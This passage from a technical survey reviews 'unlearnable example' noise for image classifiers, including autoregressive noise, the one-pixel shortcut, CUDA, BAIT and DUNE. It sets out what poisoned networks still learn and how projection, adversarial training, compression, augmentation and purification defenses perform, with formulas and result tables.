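Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, got a similar result, 13.91%, when they trained the whole network. They also tried freezing parts of a network pretrained on other images. It reached 79.27% with the first two of its four blocks frozen, but only 12.41% with the last two frozen. This fits the filter explanation, since frozen early layers cannot adapt to the rule.

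The noise is less effective under a strict limit on each pixel. The rule can produce a few extreme values, and if these were clipped, the pattern would no longer follow the rule. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore scaled down the whole pattern until its largest value was 8/255. Accuracy with this weaker noise was 20.49%.

They also mixed poisoned and clean pictures. A network trained on only the clean 5% of CIFAR-10 scored 74.97%, and adding the poisoned 95% lowered its accuracy to 62.69%. With 40% clean data, the drop was much smaller, from 90.84% to 87.63%. Poisoned pictures can therefore lower accuracy even when a developer also has clean ones.

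### One pixel for each class

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reduced the pattern to a single pixel. They set the pixel at one position to the same colour in every training picture of a class, using a different combination of position and colour for each class.

They chose the pixel by searching the pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 positions, and they considered the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each either fully off or fully on. This gives 8,192 candidates per class. For position $p$ and colour $c$, the score is

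$$G(p,c)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_x\,D_x}{\operatorname{variance}_x\,D_x},\qquad D_x=\sum_{j=1}^{3}|x_j(p)-c_j|,$$

where $D_x$ is the total change to the three colour values in picture $x$. A high score means that the new colour differs from the old one by a large and steady amount.

Suppose a class has three pictures. One candidate changes them by 2.0, 2.2 and 2.1, and a second changes them by 3.0, 0.5 and 2.8. Both average 2.1, but the variance is 0.007 for the first and 1.29 for the second, giving scores of about 315 and 1.6. The first scores higher because its colour stands out in every picture. With the second, one picture already has nearly the same colour at that position, so the change there is hard to notice.

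The usual limit of 8/255 per value does not apply to the one-pixel shortcut, which can change a pixel from black to white. The change to the whole picture is still not unusually large in Euclidean length. Moving all three colours of one pixel across their full range gives a length of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, almost the same as changing all 3,072 values by 8/255.

The search took about 30 seconds. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.01% to 15.56%, DenseNet-121 scored 11.45%, and two compact vision transformers scored about 18%. Larger networks were no safer. Wu and colleagues trained six versions of one design, with 0.37 million to 145.84 million parameters, and all scored between 14% and 22%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, where the attack alters one of the 50,176 pixels in an image, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68%.

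Choosing the pixel carefully matters a lot. With a random position and colour for each class, accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. When Wu and colleagues kept the chosen positions but gave the pixel a random colour in each picture, accuracy was 46.22%. When they instead gave each class a fixed colour and let the position vary, accuracy was 85.34%. Position seems to carry more of the signal than colour, though neither alone is enough for the full effect.

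An owner who sees only some of the pictures can still use the method. Wu and colleagues searched 1% of the training set, applied the result to all of it, and measured an accuracy of 32.87%. Changing more pixels makes the attack stronger but easier to see. Changing three pixels per picture lowered accuracy to 9.74%, about what guessing would give.

### A different blur for each class

Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, used blurring in place of added noise. The name stands for "Convolution-based Unlearnable DAtaset". For each class, the program makes a 3 by 3 filter by setting one randomly chosen weight to 1 and drawing the other eight evenly between 0 and 0.3. It then replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it and divides the picture by its largest value, so that all values stay between 0 and 1:

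$$\tilde{x}=\frac{x*s_y}{\max(x*s_y)}.$$

The symbol $*$ stands for applying the filter, and $s_y$ is the filter for label $y$. If the weight of 1 is off-centre, the picture also moves by one pixel. The attacker keeps the random seed secret and deletes the originals.

A single row of pixels illustrates the effect. Let the values be 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, a step from black to white that continues in both directions, and let the filter weights be 0.3, 1 and 0.3. Filtering gives 0, 0, 0.3, 1.3, 1.6, 1.6, and dividing by 1.6 gives 0, 0, 0.19, 0.81, 1, 1. The flat parts have not changed, but the two pixels at the edge have each moved by 0.19, or about 48/255, which is six times the usual budget. Which pixels change depends on where the edge is in the row.

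CUDA therefore does not fit methods that treat a poisoned picture as $x+\delta$, with a small $\delta$ that does not depend on the picture. The difference between a CUDA picture and its original is an outline of that picture's own edges, so subtracting it from another picture would not help. Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst change within a small fixed limit, but CUDA changes the edges by much more than that limit. It reached only 44.40% accuracy on CUDA, against 88.62% on error-minimising noise. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, did considerably better by sharpening the pictures and filtering their frequencies.

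Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked original image is still dangerous. The filter has only nine weights, and a CIFAR-10 picture with its blurred copy provides 3,072 equations for them, so one pair is in principle enough to recover the filter for the whole class.

Making the CIFAR-10 version took 10.8 seconds. The results in the table are again for ResNet-18. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures.

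| Dataset | Clean training (%) | CUDA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.66 | 18.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.27 | 12.69 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 80.66 | 8.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 48.14 | 5.98 |

For the larger ImageNet pictures, Sadasivan and colleagues used 9 by 9 filters with weaker weights. A vision transformer scored 24.85% on CIFAR-10.

Blurring also destroys detail, but that alone does not explain the poor results. When Sadasivan and colleagues applied one filter to all ten classes, the network still reached 90.47%, so the blur alone lowers accuracy by about four points. They also tested a network trained on CUDA with blurred pictures. It got 99.91% right when each picture had the filter for its true class, but only 2.53% when each had the filter for the next class in the list. The second result is far worse than guessing because the network was classifying the filter.

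They also worked out a simplified case with two classes. Each clean class is a round cloud of points, one centred at $\mu$ and the other at $-\mu$, and the best classifier separates them with the flat boundary $\mu^\top x=0$. Blurring multiplies every point in class $y$ by a matrix $A_y$, which moves the centres to $yA_y\mu$ and gives each cloud its own shape, with covariance $A_y^2$. The best boundary is now curved:

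$$x^\top\left(A_{-1}^{-2}-A_1^{-2}\right)x+b^\top x+c=0.$$

The first term uses products of pixel values, which capture properties such as how strongly neighbouring pixels resemble each other. This helps separate the blurred classes but not the clean ones, which have the same shape. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, an attacker can always choose blurs that make this classifier less accurate on clean data than the original classifier.

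### Visibility, data and repetition

| | Autoregressive noise | One-pixel shortcut | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a viewer might notice | Faint texture on plain backgrounds | One pixel of pure colour | Softer edges |
| Limit on the change | Euclidean length of 1 on CIFAR-10 | None | None, but the filter weights control the blur |
| What the attacker needs to know | Picture size and labels | Labels and a sample of pictures from each class | Labels and the picture to alter |
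| Same for the whole class | The weights | Position and new colour | The filter |
| Different for each picture | The noise itself | How far the pixel changes | The change at every edge |

Of the three designs, the one-pixel shortcut is the easiest to expose by averaging the pictures in a class, because the chosen pixel has the same pure colour in every picture and stays sharp in the average. Autoregressive noise cancels out, because its random starting numbers are negative as often as positive. CUDA leaves a blurred average that does not directly show the filter.

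Whether a method needs sample pictures matters most to people who publish their pictures separately. With autoregressive noise or CUDA, they would only have to agree on the weights or the seed for each class. With the one-pixel shortcut, someone has to collect sample pictures first and tell everyone else which pixel to change.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a poor basis for ranking the designs because the scores of 11.75%, 15.56% and 18.48% come from three groups that used different training settings. CUDA's score also varied, averaging 21.34% when Sadasivan and colleagues repeated their experiment three times.

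### Designs since 2024

The same ideas have spread beyond pictures. PosCUDA (2024) applies class-specific filters to sound recordings, and RegText builds shortcuts into text. *SoK* also includes ExpShield, which inserts random tokens into text, but lists it as depending on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the network the attacker expects to face. For pictures, *SoK* lists one further method from 2024, IRP, which needs no surrogate and sets no limit on the size of the change.

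Recent work on pictures has mostly used surrogates, although Li and colleagues expected methods without them to become more common. All three of the new protective methods from 2025 in their survey use a surrogate, and Wang and colleagues' own 2026 design uses a reference model to shape its noise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, also from 2026, comes closer to generated noise, since the only models it uses are linear classifiers.

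## Does a network trained on the noise learn nothing about the images?

A test score near 10% only measures the network's final answers. The network could still have learned something about animals and vehicles during training that its answers don't reflect. This matters to a photo owner who adds noise to keep the photos from contributing to a model at all.

Nearly all of a ResNet-18's layers form a feature extractor, which turns a picture into 512 numbers called features. The last layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Suppose one feature responds to wheels and another to the noise on truck pictures. If the last layer puts all its weight on the noise feature, the network will fail to recognize trucks in pictures without the noise, even though it can detect wheels.

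### Retraining only the last layer

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for such unused features with deep feature reweighting. They trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs and saved a copy after each one. For every copy, they froze the feature extractor and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean pictures, a tenth of the training set. They measured each copy's accuracy on clean test pictures and reported the best result.

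A new last layer can classify images better than chance even on top of an untrained network, because random features carry some information about them. With a randomly initialised ResNet-18, it reached 35.97% accuracy. Only accuracy above this level is evidence that the poisoned training taught the network something useful.

| Training noise | How the noise is made | Best accuracy after retraining (%) |
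|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, sample-wise | Optimised | 69.99 |
| One random pattern per class | Generated | 66.79 |
| Autoregressive | Generated | 58.73 |
| Regions-4 | Generated | 48.09 |
| One-pixel shortcut | Chosen by searching the pictures | 47.70 |
| Patch noise of Yu and colleagues | Generated | 43.31 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | Optimised | 39.56 |
| None (random network) | – | 35.97 |
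| Error-minimising, class-wise | Optimised | 34.09 |

With one random pattern per class, the network's last layer ended at 10.03% accuracy, but at some point in training its features were good enough to classify two-thirds of clean pictures correctly. All four generated noises produced features that were better than random features. Error-minimising noise produced almost no useful features, and its class-wise form did slightly worse than no training. Error-maximising noise is also optimised but produced the best features, probably because it is made of features that networks use to recognise objects.

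The small differences in the table mean little. Picking the best of 60 copies by test accuracy slightly favours the poisoned networks, but it cannot explain gains of 20 or 30 points.

The results also vary with the network and the dataset. Autoregressive noise gave VGG-16 almost no gain (36.98%, against 35.69% for a random network), and GoogLeNet did worse than a random one, but a vision transformer gained 23 points. Class-wise random noise left useful features in all of these networks. On CIFAR-100, it raised post-retraining accuracy from 8.13% to 47.41%, but on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the poisoned network scored 27.35%, lower than a random one (32.05%).

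### Features that form early and disappear

The saved copies of the network show that, with class-wise random noise and autoregressive noise, the most useful features came from the first epochs. Further training overwrote them with features that respond to the noise.

*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) also reports that networks learn from both the picture and the noise at first, and later only from the noise. Huang and colleagues saw this in a single class when they added ships with error-minimising noise to CIFAR-100. The network recognised about 60% of clean ships early in training, then lost the ability.

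By the end of training, the noise determines the network's answer, as it did with CUDA. When Kim and Sandoval-Segura ran the same kind of test with autoregressive noise, the network classified every image correctly if the noise matched the true class and none correctly if the noise came from the next class.

Some kinds of noise do not cause overwriting. With error-maximising noise and NTGA, another optimised noise, the features kept improving throughout training, although the network's own predictions stayed poor.

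### What retraining can and cannot prove

A high score after retraining shows that the feature extractor holds information about clean pictures that a simple weighted sum can use. So an owner who wanted to keep models from learning anything from the photographs has not fully succeeded.

Retraining takes 5,000 clean, labelled pictures, and a developer who had them would do better to train a new network on them. When Yu and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-18 on just 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, it reached 82.6%, well above every score in the table.

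*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports a similar experiment on networks that learn features without labels. For several attacks, training the last layer on clean data instead of poisoned data restored some of the lost accuracy. The paper argues, however, that many developers would have no clean pictures of the right kind, because a careful owner publishes only altered ones.

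A low score is also hard to interpret, since the network may hold information that a weighted sum cannot extract. After retraining, even the network with class-wise error-minimising noise had a lower test loss than the random network, 2.037 against 2.379, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues take as a sign that every poisoned network had learned something. But the poisoned network's accuracy was also lower than the random network's, so its new last layer may just have been less confident in its mistakes.

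### When part of the data is clean

A developer who collects pictures from many people will usually get some clean ones. To find out what the poisoned pictures add, Yu and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on only the clean part of CIFAR-10 and another on the clean part plus the pictures poisoned with their generated patch noise.

| Share poisoned | Clean part alone (%) | All data together (%) |
|---|---|---|
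| 90% | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| 80% | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| 50% | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| 20% | 93.9 | 94.0 |

When 80% of the training images were poisoned, training on the clean fifth alone gave 86.5% accuracy, and training on all the data gave 86.3%. If the other 40,000 images had been clean, they would have raised accuracy to 94.7%. The noise removed that benefit without damaging what the network learned from the clean fifth. When 90% were poisoned, the altered images added about 3 of the 12 points that clean versions would have added. The results for error-minimising noise were within about half a point of these.

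In their 2022 work on autoregressive noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did find that adding noisy pictures lowered accuracy. A network trained only on the clean fifth of the data reached 87.90%. Accuracy fell to 83.28% when they added pictures with autoregressive noise, to 84.98% with one random pattern per class, and to 83.01% with Regions-16, a pattern of 16 coloured squares that resembles the patches of Yu and colleagues. Since such similar noise gave different results, the training settings probably matter. Both groups agree that a network gains little or nothing from the noisy pictures, but it is unsettled whether adding them also lowers accuracy by a few points.

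In either case, the developer ends up with a working model.

### When whole classes are poisoned

The outcome is very different if the noise covers every image in a class, because the network then has no clean examples of that class. Yu and colleagues poisoned one, three or five randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes and left the others clean.

| Classes poisoned | Accuracy on clean classes (%) | Accuracy on poisoned classes (%) |
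|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 93.2 | 2.9 |

These figures are for generated noise, and error-minimising noise again gave about the same results. Poisoning a random fifth of all the pictures had left accuracy at 94.0%, but poisoning a single class, a tenth of the data, reduced accuracy on that class almost to zero.

Accuracy on the poisoned classes is far below the 10% expected from random guessing because the network has learned to give their labels only when it detects the noise. It assigns clean images, which lack the noise, to other classes. When Huang and colleagues poisoned the bird images with error-minimising noise, the network mislabelled clean birds but did not start labelling other things as birds.

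A network can score poorly on a class and still represent its pictures. Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise to the pictures of 50 people in a face dataset of more than 10,000 people. The trained network correctly named those 50 in only 16% of clean pictures. They then tried face verification, which compares the features of two photographs to judge whether they show the same person. It still worked well for the 50 people, though less well than for the others.

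The network had learned to describe faces in general from the other people's clean photographs, and could do so even for faces it had never learned to name. Huang and colleagues note that photographs of about 2,600 people are enough to train a good feature extractor for faces. Verification failed only when they poisoned the whole dataset. The chance that the system would rate a matching pair as more alike than a mismatched pair then fell from 99.75% to 53.21%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

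In their face experiments with generated noise, Yu and colleagues tested only whether the network could name people. Its 13.6% accuracy on the protected people therefore does not rule out that it could match faces successfully.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Developers often take a network that someone else trained on a large collection of pictures and adapt it to their own data. Such a network has useful features before it is trained on any noise. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) found error-minimising noise much less effective on networks with pretrained weights, especially when the feature extractor stayed frozen. Two papers from 2026 extend this result to generated noise.

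In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained all of its layers on poisoned CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also used ImageNet weights but froze the first convolution and the first block of layers. The last noise in each half of the table is the paper's own design.

| Study and noise | How the noise is made | Random start (%) | Pretrained start (%) |
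|---|---|---|---|
| Li: patch noise of Yu and colleagues | Generated | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| Li: error-minimising | Optimised | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| Li: BAIT | Optimised | 10.18 | 14.40 |
| Wang: autoregressive | Generated | 13.91 | 64.05 |
| Wang: error-minimising | Optimised | 18.47 | 65.19 |
| Wang: SSC | Optimised | 12.34 | 32.96 |

In the tests of Li and colleagues, the pretrained network reached 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10, so patch noise still lowered its accuracy by 30 points and error-minimising noise by 22. On CIFAR-100, error-minimising noise had almost no effect (55.53%, against 55.73% with clean data), while patch noise lowered accuracy to 36.98%. With a larger network, ResNet-50, error-minimising noise did more harm than patch noise on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 57.54% and 65.00% respectively. Pretraining weakens both kinds of noise, and neither is consistently more resistant to it.

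The error-minimising scores for a random start match Huang and colleagues' figures to the second decimal on all four networks, so Li and colleagues probably copied them. That makes the comparison between the two columns less exact. In a further experiment that isolates the effect better, accuracy on clean pictures fell steadily as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained blocks with random ones.

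Accuracy also depends on the dataset used for pretraining. With patch noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 60.64% after pretraining on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs, but 38.53% after pretraining on images of house numbers.

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to the early layers. When these layers are pretrained and frozen, they produce nearly the same features with and without the noise, with a similarity above 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Pretrained layers respond mainly to the broad shapes of natural pictures, while the noise is relatively stronger in fine detail. Wang and colleagues tested this by pretraining a network on CIFAR-100 with extra classifiers attached to its early layers, which pushed those layers to pick out features that identify objects. Accuracy under autoregressive noise rose from 53.65% to 66.91%.

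The exact recovery under autoregressive noise is uncertain because the paper also reports 79.27% for frozen early layers, in a table that labels the layers differently. Both figures are far above the result from a random start.

### Noise built to withstand pretraining

BAIT, the design of Li and colleagues, makes the noise compete directly with the picture. It has one pattern per class and normally uses a pretrained network to compute them:

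$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),y^j\big)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),y^i\big),\qquad i\ne j.$$

Here $x^i$ is a picture from class $i$, and $\delta^j$ is the noise for another class $j$. The condition on the right describes normal training, for example on cats with cat noise and the label "cat". The program then puts dog noise on a cat and adjusts the noise until the network classifies the picture as "dog". This requires the noise to outweigh everything the pretrained network has learned about cats.

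The program starts with the wrong class that the network scores highest, moves on to random classes and finishes with the class it scores lowest. BAIT held accuracy to 23.68% with only the first stage and to 14.40% with all three. The same noise held a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 to 20.58%.

Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC) is meant to hide the noise from the early layers. When computing the noise, Wang and colleagues penalise differences between the early features of the poisoned picture and those a frozen reference network produces for the clean picture. SSC held accuracy to 32.96%, about half the level under the older noises. With the extra classifiers during pretraining, accuracy rose to 47.17%.

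Computing ordinary error-minimising noise on a pretrained network does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues reduced accuracy to 28% when the developer used the same weights, but accuracy was 45% or higher with other weights, and an owner cannot predict which weights a developer will use.

Both new designs compute their noise with a model, though BAIT's model does not have to be pretrained. When Li and colleagues started it from random weights, BAIT still limited a pretrained ResNet-18 to 22.83% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.77% when BAIT's model was pretrained. Neither paper offers a generated pattern that remains as effective.

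Pretraining also lets a developer gain more from a mixed collection. When Li and colleagues poisoned 90% of CIFAR-10, a pretrained network reached 67.57% accuracy after training on the clean tenth alone and 74.91% when they added the pictures with patch noise. That is 44% of the gain clean pictures would have brought, compared with about a quarter when Yu and colleagues started from random weights. Adding pictures poisoned with BAIT raised accuracy to 71.88%, about a quarter of the gain from clean pictures.

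## Can the noise be removed?

A developer who suspects poisoning can clean the pictures before training, or change the training so that the noise no longer helps. Every defense relies on an assumption about the noise, for example that it always points in the same direction or never changes a pixel by much. An attacker who knows the assumption can often use noise that violates it.

### Deleting what a linear model finds

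Subtracting the class average removes a pattern shared by every picture in a class, but accuracy stayed low when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried this in 2023. After the subtraction, ResNet-18 scored 12.62% on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures when the training data had been poisoned with the one-pixel shortcut, and 13.05% when it had been poisoned with the patch noise of Yu and colleagues. Algebra suggests why. If the clean pictures in a class average to $\mu_y$ and the noise is $\delta_y$, subtracting the class average from a poisoned picture $x+\delta_y$ leaves $x-\mu_y$. The noise is gone, but every picture now carries $-\mu_y$, another pattern tied to the label. The developer also can't make the same correction at test time without knowing the class.

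Their own method, orthogonal projection, treats all pictures alike. It assumes that a weighted sum of the pixels can pick out the noise.

1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned pictures. For CIFAR-10 this gives ten columns of 3,072 weights, which form a matrix $W$.
2. Convert the columns of $W$ into directions that are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. A standard calculation called QR decomposition does this and gives a matrix $Q$.
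3. Delete each picture's component along those directions: $x_r = x - QQ^\top x$.
4. Train the real network on the results.

Suppose each picture has two values, and the attacker adds (3, 4) to every cat and (−3, −4) to every dog. The linear model puts its weights roughly along $q = (0.6, 0.8)$, which is (3, 4) scaled to length 1. With cat noise, a picture with clean values (4, 2) becomes (7, 6), and its component along $q$ is 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9. Subtracting $9q$ = (5.4, 7.2) leaves (1.6, −1.2). With dog noise, the same picture becomes (1, −2), its component is −1, and the remainder is again (1.6, −1.2). The clean picture has a component of 4 and leaves the same remainder. The projection therefore removes the noise without using the label, but it also removes the picture's own component along $q$.

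Projection removes at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. It raised accuracy to 90.37% with one random pattern per class and to 87.94% with the one-pixel shortcut. For the one-pixel shortcut, the altered pixels stood out in the linear model's weights. On clean data, projection lowered accuracy from 94.37% to 90.16%.

The method reduces accuracy much more on CIFAR-100, where it deletes up to 100 directions. Accuracy fell from 74.14% to 26.78% when the method was applied to clean data, compared with 51.23% when it was applied to data with class-wise random noise. Clean data probably does worse because, when there is no noise, the linear model picks directions that help to identify objects.

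The method does not work on autoregressive noise. Accuracy was 13.77% without projection and 13.03% with it. The linear model correctly classified 53.97% of the training pictures with this noise and 53.94% of the clean ones, so the noise did not help it classify them. Because the random starting numbers in this noise cancel out, no fixed weighted sum of pixels is higher on average for one class than for another. The linear model therefore learns ordinary picture features, and projection removes those features and leaves the noise in place.

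But how well a linear model fits the poisoned pictures does not always predict how well projection works. The linear model fitted every picture with sample-wise error-minimising noise, yet projection restored accuracy to only 65.17%, perhaps because ten directions capture only part of noise that varies between pictures. It fitted only 31.48% of the pictures with NTGA noise, but projection restored accuracy to 82.21%.

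### Training on worst-case pictures

Adversarial training assumes that the noise changes each pixel only slightly. At every step, the training program looks for the small change that most increases the network's loss, and trains the network on the changed picture:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \max_{\|\rho\|_\infty\le\eta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i+\rho),y_i\big).$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is a poisoned picture, $\rho$ is the program's change and $\eta$ is its budget. With a large enough budget, $\rho$ can cancel the noise or replace it with the pattern for another class. A network that relies on the noise then makes serious errors and has to find features that remain after the change.

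Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used three steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Training pictures | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Orthogonal projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37 | 87.16 | 90.16 |
| One random pattern per class | 10.03 | 86.36 | 90.37 |
| Regions-4 | 10.32 | 85.74 | 86.87 |
| Patch noise of Yu and colleagues | 25.75 | 86.18 | 87.99 |
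| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35 | 11.77 | 87.94 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77 | 84.09 | 13.03 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56 | 85.64 | 65.17 |
| Error-maximising, sample-wise | 7.96 | 85.32 | 14.74 |

Adversarial training reached about 84 to 87% accuracy on every noise in the table except the one-pixel shortcut, which changes a pixel by far more than 8/255. On the other noises, it did almost as well as on clean data, so most of the remaining loss of accuracy comes from adversarial training itself, which lowers accuracy by 7 points on clean CIFAR-10 and by 15 on clean CIFAR-100. It also takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training, because each of the three PGD steps needs its own forward and backward pass.

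The training budget has to suit the noise. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested error-minimising noise with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 10.13% with a training budget of 2/255, 76.53% with 6/255 and 61.70% with 16/255. The model can still use the noise if the training budget is too small, and it has trouble learning the objects if the budget is too large.

An attacker can respond with stronger noise, although it is easier to see. Zhu, Yu and Gao proved that if noise with budget $\epsilon$ can make a dataset linearly separable, then noise with budget $\epsilon+\eta$ can keep it separable under adversarial training with budget $\eta$. The extra $\eta$ offsets whatever the training removes. Since 8/255 is enough to make CIFAR-10 almost perfectly separable, noise of about 16/255 should withstand training at 8/255. A developer cannot simply raise the training budget to match, because Huang and colleagues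 note that adversarial training at 16/255 or 24/255 has trouble converging even on CIFAR-10.

### Compressing the pictures

Compression takes much less computation. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) applied simple compression to CIFAR-10 pictures from 12 availability attacks and restored accuracy to 81.73% on average. Converting a picture to greyscale replaces each pixel's three colour values with one brightness value, which weakens noise made of coloured tints. JPEG reduces fine detail. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and rapidly changing waves, and stores the rapid ones only roughly. This removes most of the faint noise on individual pixels, which consists largely of rapid waves.

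*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) tested JPEG compression on pictures poisoned to mislead image generators. Before compression, most changes to the pixel values were close to the largest increase or decrease the noise budget allowed. After compression at a quality setting of 25, the changes formed a single bell-shaped distribution, much like random error.

### Augmentation that attacks the noise

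Most of these noises still work after ordinary random crops and flips, so developers have tried stronger changes. Zhu, Yu and Gao combined random resizing, colour changes and greyscale conversion with adversarial noise from a two-layer network, which computed the noise more than three times as fast as ResNet-18. Against Regions-16 noise, the augmentations alone restored accuracy to 77.20%, and adding the adversarial noise raised it to 93.51%, close to the usual result with clean data. The combination restored accuracy to 80.20% against autoregressive noise, but only to 61.19% against error-maximising noise.

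UEraser, a method from 2023, makes several copies of each picture with random augmentations, such as warped colour patterns and shuffled colour channels, and trains the network on the copy with the highest loss. A high loss suggests that the augmentation has disrupted the noise.

In October 2026, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replaced this trial and error with a search that follows gradients. They first train a ResNet-18 on the poisoned pictures until it depends on the noise, then freeze it. The program next learns how often to apply each of up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and inverting bright pixels. It does so by maximising

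$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(T_\theta(x)),y\big)-\lambda_1\|\phi(T_\theta(x))-\phi(x)\|_2^2-\lambda_2\|T_\theta(x)-x\|_2^2.$$

Here $f_w$ is the frozen network and $T_\theta$ is the augmentation. The first term rewards changes that make the frozen network fail. The other two penalise large changes to the features that a separate pretrained network $\phi$ extracts from the picture, and to the picture's pixels. Without these penalties, the search could succeed by destroying the object as well as the noise.

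Dang and colleagues compared their method with random choices from the same operations and with UEraser, using the same 200-epoch training schedule for all three. They ran the search on error-minimising noise and also applied the result to other types of noise.

| Noise | Gradient search (%) | Random choice (%) | UEraser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 80.0 | 77.29 | 83.88 |
| Autoregressive | 22.10 | 48.01 | 89.36 |
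| NTGA | 54.95 | 80.28 | 90.21 |
| NTGA, with a new search on NTGA | 85.88 | 80.28 | 90.21 |

With ResNet-18, the gradient search beat random choice when the search and the final training used the same kind of noise. Its result transferred unreliably to the other five noises, beating random choice on two, including error-maximising noise (80.0% against 77.29%), and losing on three. The older UEraser did better than the gradient search on all six noises in the study. Dang and colleagues suggest that errors build up when their program approximates gradients for operations that have none. They did not run a separate search for autoregressive noise, so the 22.10% reflects poor transfer, and it is unknown how well the method could do on that noise.

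### Rebuilding the pictures with a generative model

Purification uses a model of what natural pictures look like. In the diffusion version, the developer adds enough random noise to a picture to hide the attacker's pattern. A diffusion model, which has learned to turn random noise into pictures step by step, then reconstructs a clean version. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) used such a model to turn poisoned pictures into "learnable examples". These gave higher accuracy than other countermeasures in every test but one, where accuracy was 0.6 points lower.

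Another design, D-VAE, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it. Limiting the information in the code lets D-VAE separate the noise from the picture without clean examples. Wang and colleagues find that generative purification achieves strong restoration but consider it hard to scale, because it needs elaborate models and often extra data. A developer with enough similar clean pictures to train a good diffusion model may also have less need for the poisoned ones.

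### Detecting that a collection is poisoned

A developer has to suspect the noise before trying to remove it, and high accuracy on held-out poisoned pictures gives them no reason to. Zhu, Yu and Gao detect the noise by testing how easily a simple network learns it. They train a network with only two layers and call the dataset poisoned if the network classifies more than 70% of its own training pictures correctly. The network scored 57.33% on clean CIFAR-10, 99.13% with one random pattern per class and 99.98% with Regions-16.

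In a second test, they shifted every pixel value by half the full range, trained a ResNet-18 on the shifted pictures and tested it on unshifted ones. The shift ruins ordinary picture features but hardly affects the noise. Accuracy was below 50% for clean data and above 90% for autoregressive noise.

Both tests apply to a whole dataset and cannot identify which pictures were altered. They are also less sensitive to partly poisoned datasets. With random class-wise noise, the shift test gave 77.53% when 60% of the pictures were poisoned, but 65.92% when 40% were, which is below the threshold. False alarms are harder to assess because the study included only three clean datasets. A clean set of handwritten digits, for example, would fail the two-layer test because the digits are so easy to classify.

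### Noise designed to survive removal

Most countermeasures target one kind of signal, so an attacker can combine two. For example, when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the one-pixel shortcut with error-minimising noise added, accuracy reached only 12.22% under adversarial training and 39.43% under orthogonal projection.

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) developed this idea. Its noise, DUNE, has a faint pattern for each picture and a colour tint for each class. PGD computes the pattern so that trained networks mistake the picture for one from the class three places after its own in the list of classes. A gradient-free search chooses the tint, which is one number each for red, green and blue. Both calculations use five copies of a ResNet-18 saved at different stages of training, so DUNE is not a non-adversarial perturbation.

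The pattern and the tint each make up for a weakness of the other. With one trained copy and only the pattern, JPEG compression restored accuracy to 80.66% and greyscale conversion restored it to 18.68%. With only the tint, the figures were 47.25% and 70.93%. With both, they were 42.54% and 17.99%, and using five copies lowered them further.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested older noises under seven countermeasures. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, averaged over three runs. "Diffusion" is a purification method called ECLIPSE, and COIN is a 2025 method that applies random matrix transformations and targets the blurring in CUDA.

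| Countermeasure | Random pattern per class | Patch noise | Autoregressive | One-pixel shortcut | CUDA | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 22.7 | 11.7 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 13.3 |
| Adversarial training | 84.7 | 81.2 | 83.8 | 40.3 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| UEraser | 90.2 | 85.9 | 45.8 | 46.6 | 40.8 | 19.6 |
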